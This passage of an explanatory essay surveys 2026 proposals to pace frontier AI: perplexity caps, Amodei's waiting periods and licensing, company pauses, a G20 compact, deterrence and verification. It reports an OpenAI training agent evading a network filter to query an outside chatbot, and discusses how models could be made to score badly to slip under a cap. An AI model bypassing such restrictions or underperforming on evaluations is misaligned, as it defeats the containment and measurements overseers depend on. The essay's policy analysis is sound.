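| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities", which Pachocki cannot specify |

The percentages assume natural logarithms, the usual convention for this measure. With base-2 logarithms they would run from 50 to 62 percent.

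An increase from 37 to 47 percent applies to every token, so over a typical passage of 100 tokens it makes the correct text about ten billion times more probable. To improve that much, a model has to learn a great deal about what the text means. Code, for example, is easier to predict if the model understands what the program is for.

Pachocki gives four caveats:

- Companies test on different data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare.
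- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about.
- It misses progress made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Near that floor, smaller gains in perplexity would correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

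Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the figures but thinks the measure misses "at least half the picture". He points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity cap just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

The way a company divides text into tokens also affects its model's score. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model that uses them can get a worse score even if it understands the text just as well. Scoring per character instead of per token would fix this, but not the differences in test data. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set was small.

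Perplexity also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people overall. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people predicted text worse than even a very small language model, about the size of the first GPT. By this measure, language models surpassed people before they could reliably write a coherent paragraph. The human score is therefore not a useful zero point for a cap, since a model far better than people at predicting text might still be worse at most other things.

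It is also impossible to tell from a score which abilities a model will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level, and Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. A limit of 0.70 would be a reasonable point to pause and assess, but nobody knows whether the danger starts there, starts at 0.65, or already started at 0.76.

A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over the older idea of limiting computing power, because it would account for improvements in algorithms, which a limit on chips or electricity would not. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fixed amount of computing power will train a model as good as one that would have needed nine times as much two years earlier.

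### A slower pace

Dario Amodei wants neither a ban nor an indefinite pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument from September that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment. In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, describe how they would work:

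1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models. The government can block training or use, as well as release, if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
4. A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.
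5. An agency sets capability thresholds, with safety and security requirements for each, and blocks models that pass a threshold without meeting them.

The fifth principle resembles OpenAI's thresholds, but adds a government agency to enforce them. Amodei wants the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to do that job. The center gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It would need far more to inspect companies that spend that much on computing in a day or less.

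Amodei compares the fourth principle to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would slow development only a little at first, but more as AI research accelerated. If developing a new model takes nine months, a 90-day wait makes the cycle about a third longer. If AI cuts development to one month, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. However fast development became, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year to help build their successors. A 60-day wait would allow about six.

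The strongest objection to Amodei's plan is that it would not slow progress enough. Four generations a year could still be very fast. If each were twice as capable as the last, capability would grow sixteenfold in a year. Older models could also keep doing research during the wait between generations. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

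The wait would probably exempt research on alignment and security, but it is unclear which research would qualify. For example, training models on human ratings was partly a safety technique, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. A company might also release a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and argue that none is "significantly" more capable.

Companies that agreed to slow down could face antitrust law. Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

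### Pauses and delays in 2026

Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of its own. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That would still allow about 26 model generations a year, so for now it is mainly a test of whether such a rule works. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait.

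Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei says no safety incident prompted the decision and that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems. InfoCom adds that dozens of technical employees have moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others will join them.

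Those are real gains, but the delay is short compared with the acceleration. The Straits Times cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At double speed, stopping all work for six weeks would only cancel the extra progress from the six weeks before. Anthropic has not stopped all work. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, points out that the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

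OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had evaded a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot ("OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs", September 2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic says it acted before an incident rather than in response to one. Both companies decided for themselves when to stop and restart.

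### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain will lead the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
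- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These principles for keeping control don't specify when anyone would have to stop. AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026, and those standards might supply some of the missing detail.

The leaders' summit is on November 27 and 28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham says the world can't wait that long. OpenAI hopes AI will be doing a significant fraction of its research four months after the summit.

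Burnham needs the United States and China to agree, and few people know what form the agreement will take, according to a Politico analysis summarized by the Greek news site Enikos. One official familiar with the discussions spoke of building something like a coalition of the willing. Britain has started with close allies and is already working on shared AI security standards with Canada, whose prime minister signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September (The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*). A group of middle-sized countries could agree on how to test models and refuse to buy those that fail. But most frontier models come from the United States and China, the two countries hardest to persuade, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

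### Deterrence between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who has since moved to Meta, argue that even without a treaty, countries could deter each other from making a bid for dominance through AI. If one country tried, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with attacks on its data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that was supposed to prevent nuclear war. To make it more stable, they want countries to spell out how they would escalate and to keep data centers away from cities.

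Under this approach, rival governments would do the enforcing, acting when they believed somebody was getting too close to superintelligence. The strongest objection is that they could easily be wrong. Under nuclear deterrence, a country can wait until it detects an attack and then retaliate. To stop a superintelligence, it would have to strike before the project succeeded, based on guesses about what was happening inside a rival's computers. It might wait too long, or it might act out of excess caution and start a war over an ordinary commercial model.

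Sabotage would also work less well if progress came mainly from better algorithms, which bombs can't destroy. But deterrence doesn't require a country to trust its rivals, so it is more useful if negotiations fail.

### How anyone would check

Each proposal requires someone to find out what companies or governments are doing. Large data centers are the easiest thing to detect because they use so much electricity, but it is harder to tell what goes on inside them.

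| Proposal | What inspectors would have to know | An obvious way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | What a system will be able to do, preferably before training | Train it in another country |
| Perplexity cap | The model's score on a shared test | Improve the model after pretraining |
| Waiting period | What staff and AI agents use each model for | Describe capability research as safety work |
| Deterrence | How close a rival's secret project is | Hide the project or spread it over many sites |

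Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but under a perplexity cap they might want them to score badly. A company could submit an early version of its model or choose test data that the model predicts poorly. Inspectors would have to run the test themselves, on text the company had not seen.

Embedded evaluators would be well placed to enforce a waiting period, because they could check records of what people inside the company used a model for. But thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly to protect their intellectual property. The newsletter also warns that companies could easily game a required risk report, and says Anthropic already has one safety framework written to satisfy California law and another that it treats as the real one.

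According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Approval could then make companies look safe without making them safer. This objection applies to OpenAI's thresholds as well as Amodei's. A complete ban on training larger models would avoid the problem, but it would also stop many harmless models.

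### Would China go along?

Hot Air argues that slowing the frontier is impossible because China "will not adhere to this model". It cites an index that puts a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a plan for AI that improves itself, which 33 Chinese researchers published in September. A close score on one index makes a long American pause look riskier, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies are equally good at automating research.

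Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. InfoCom reports that he wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from remotely using data centers abroad, and protect American models from theft. That would give American companies enough of a lead to be careful. According to Infobae, he also wants an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to the SALT treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. He says such a limit is just at the edge of what is possible.

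The two halves of this policy conflict to some extent, because it is hard to persuade a government to accept a shared limit while trying to keep its country behind in AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's state-run Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to maintain Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. But the United States could also offer to relax its export controls on China in return for inspections.

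Sanders compares the problem to the Cold War, when Ronald Reagan, a committed anti-communist, negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The treaty suggests that rivals can reach an agreement, but compliance would be harder to check for AI. Satellites could count missile silos, whereas an AI model can be copied onto a hard drive. The American and Chinese governments would also have to believe that a superintelligence might escape their control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a trend toward recursive self-improvement, as Hot Air notes. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

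The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. American rules could show China that limits are workable and give inspectors some practice. But if China did not follow, every month of delay would reduce the American lead.

### Too weak or too strong?

Sanders thinks a driver heading for a cliff should hit the brakes, but that Amodei only wants to "ease up on the gas pedal". Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, likes Amodei's principles but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. According to Common Dreams, the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. That is close to the opposite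 of Amodei's fifth principle. Bullock suggests writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which seems a fair test.

Critics on the other side think the plan would protect Anthropic from competitors. Hot Air says Anthropic has funded or has close ties to most of the organizations that could act as auditors. It also reproduces a complaint that Anthropic's sample legislation would apply to models trained with 10^25 calculations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. A threshold that low would burden many smaller companies, although legislators could raise it by changing one number.

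The charge of self-interest is weaker against the waiting period, which would hold back the leading company most. The leader would have to wait to use its best model, while a company far behind could use models that had already completed their wait. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* acknowledges that any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but says Anthropic's leaders seem sincere.

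Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one. He was responding to a call from Anthropic in June. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay in September, which didn't commit him to anything, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since accepted real delays, so Giansiracusa's prediction already looks too strong.

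### The cost of waiting

Delay would also lead to more deaths if superintelligence could cure most diseases. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares building it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. Suppose people have 40 more years to live on average, and superintelligence would either kill them at once or give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived. At that death rate, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Building it would therefore increase their life expectancy if the chance of catastrophe was below about 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400).

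This calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it is little help in judging a delay of a year or two. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Even if superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths from its first day, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. For a six-week delay, the figure is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Reductions this small should be easy to achieve if Amodei is right that extra time could greatly reduce the risk. A pause might not achieve them if companies spent it waiting around, or if it let a more reckless developer take the lead.

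Both calculations count only people alive today. If future generations matter as well, the case for waiting is much stronger. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that, for a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live, reducing the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers what is best for people now alive and favors moving quickly to very capable AI, then pausing briefly before putting it to full use. Safety researchers would probably learn the most during that pause because they could study the actual system. MIRI would object that a system that capable might already be able to take control. Bostrom also finds that the best timing depends on whose interests come first, since a healthy 20-year-old can wait much longer than someone who is 80 or seriously ill.
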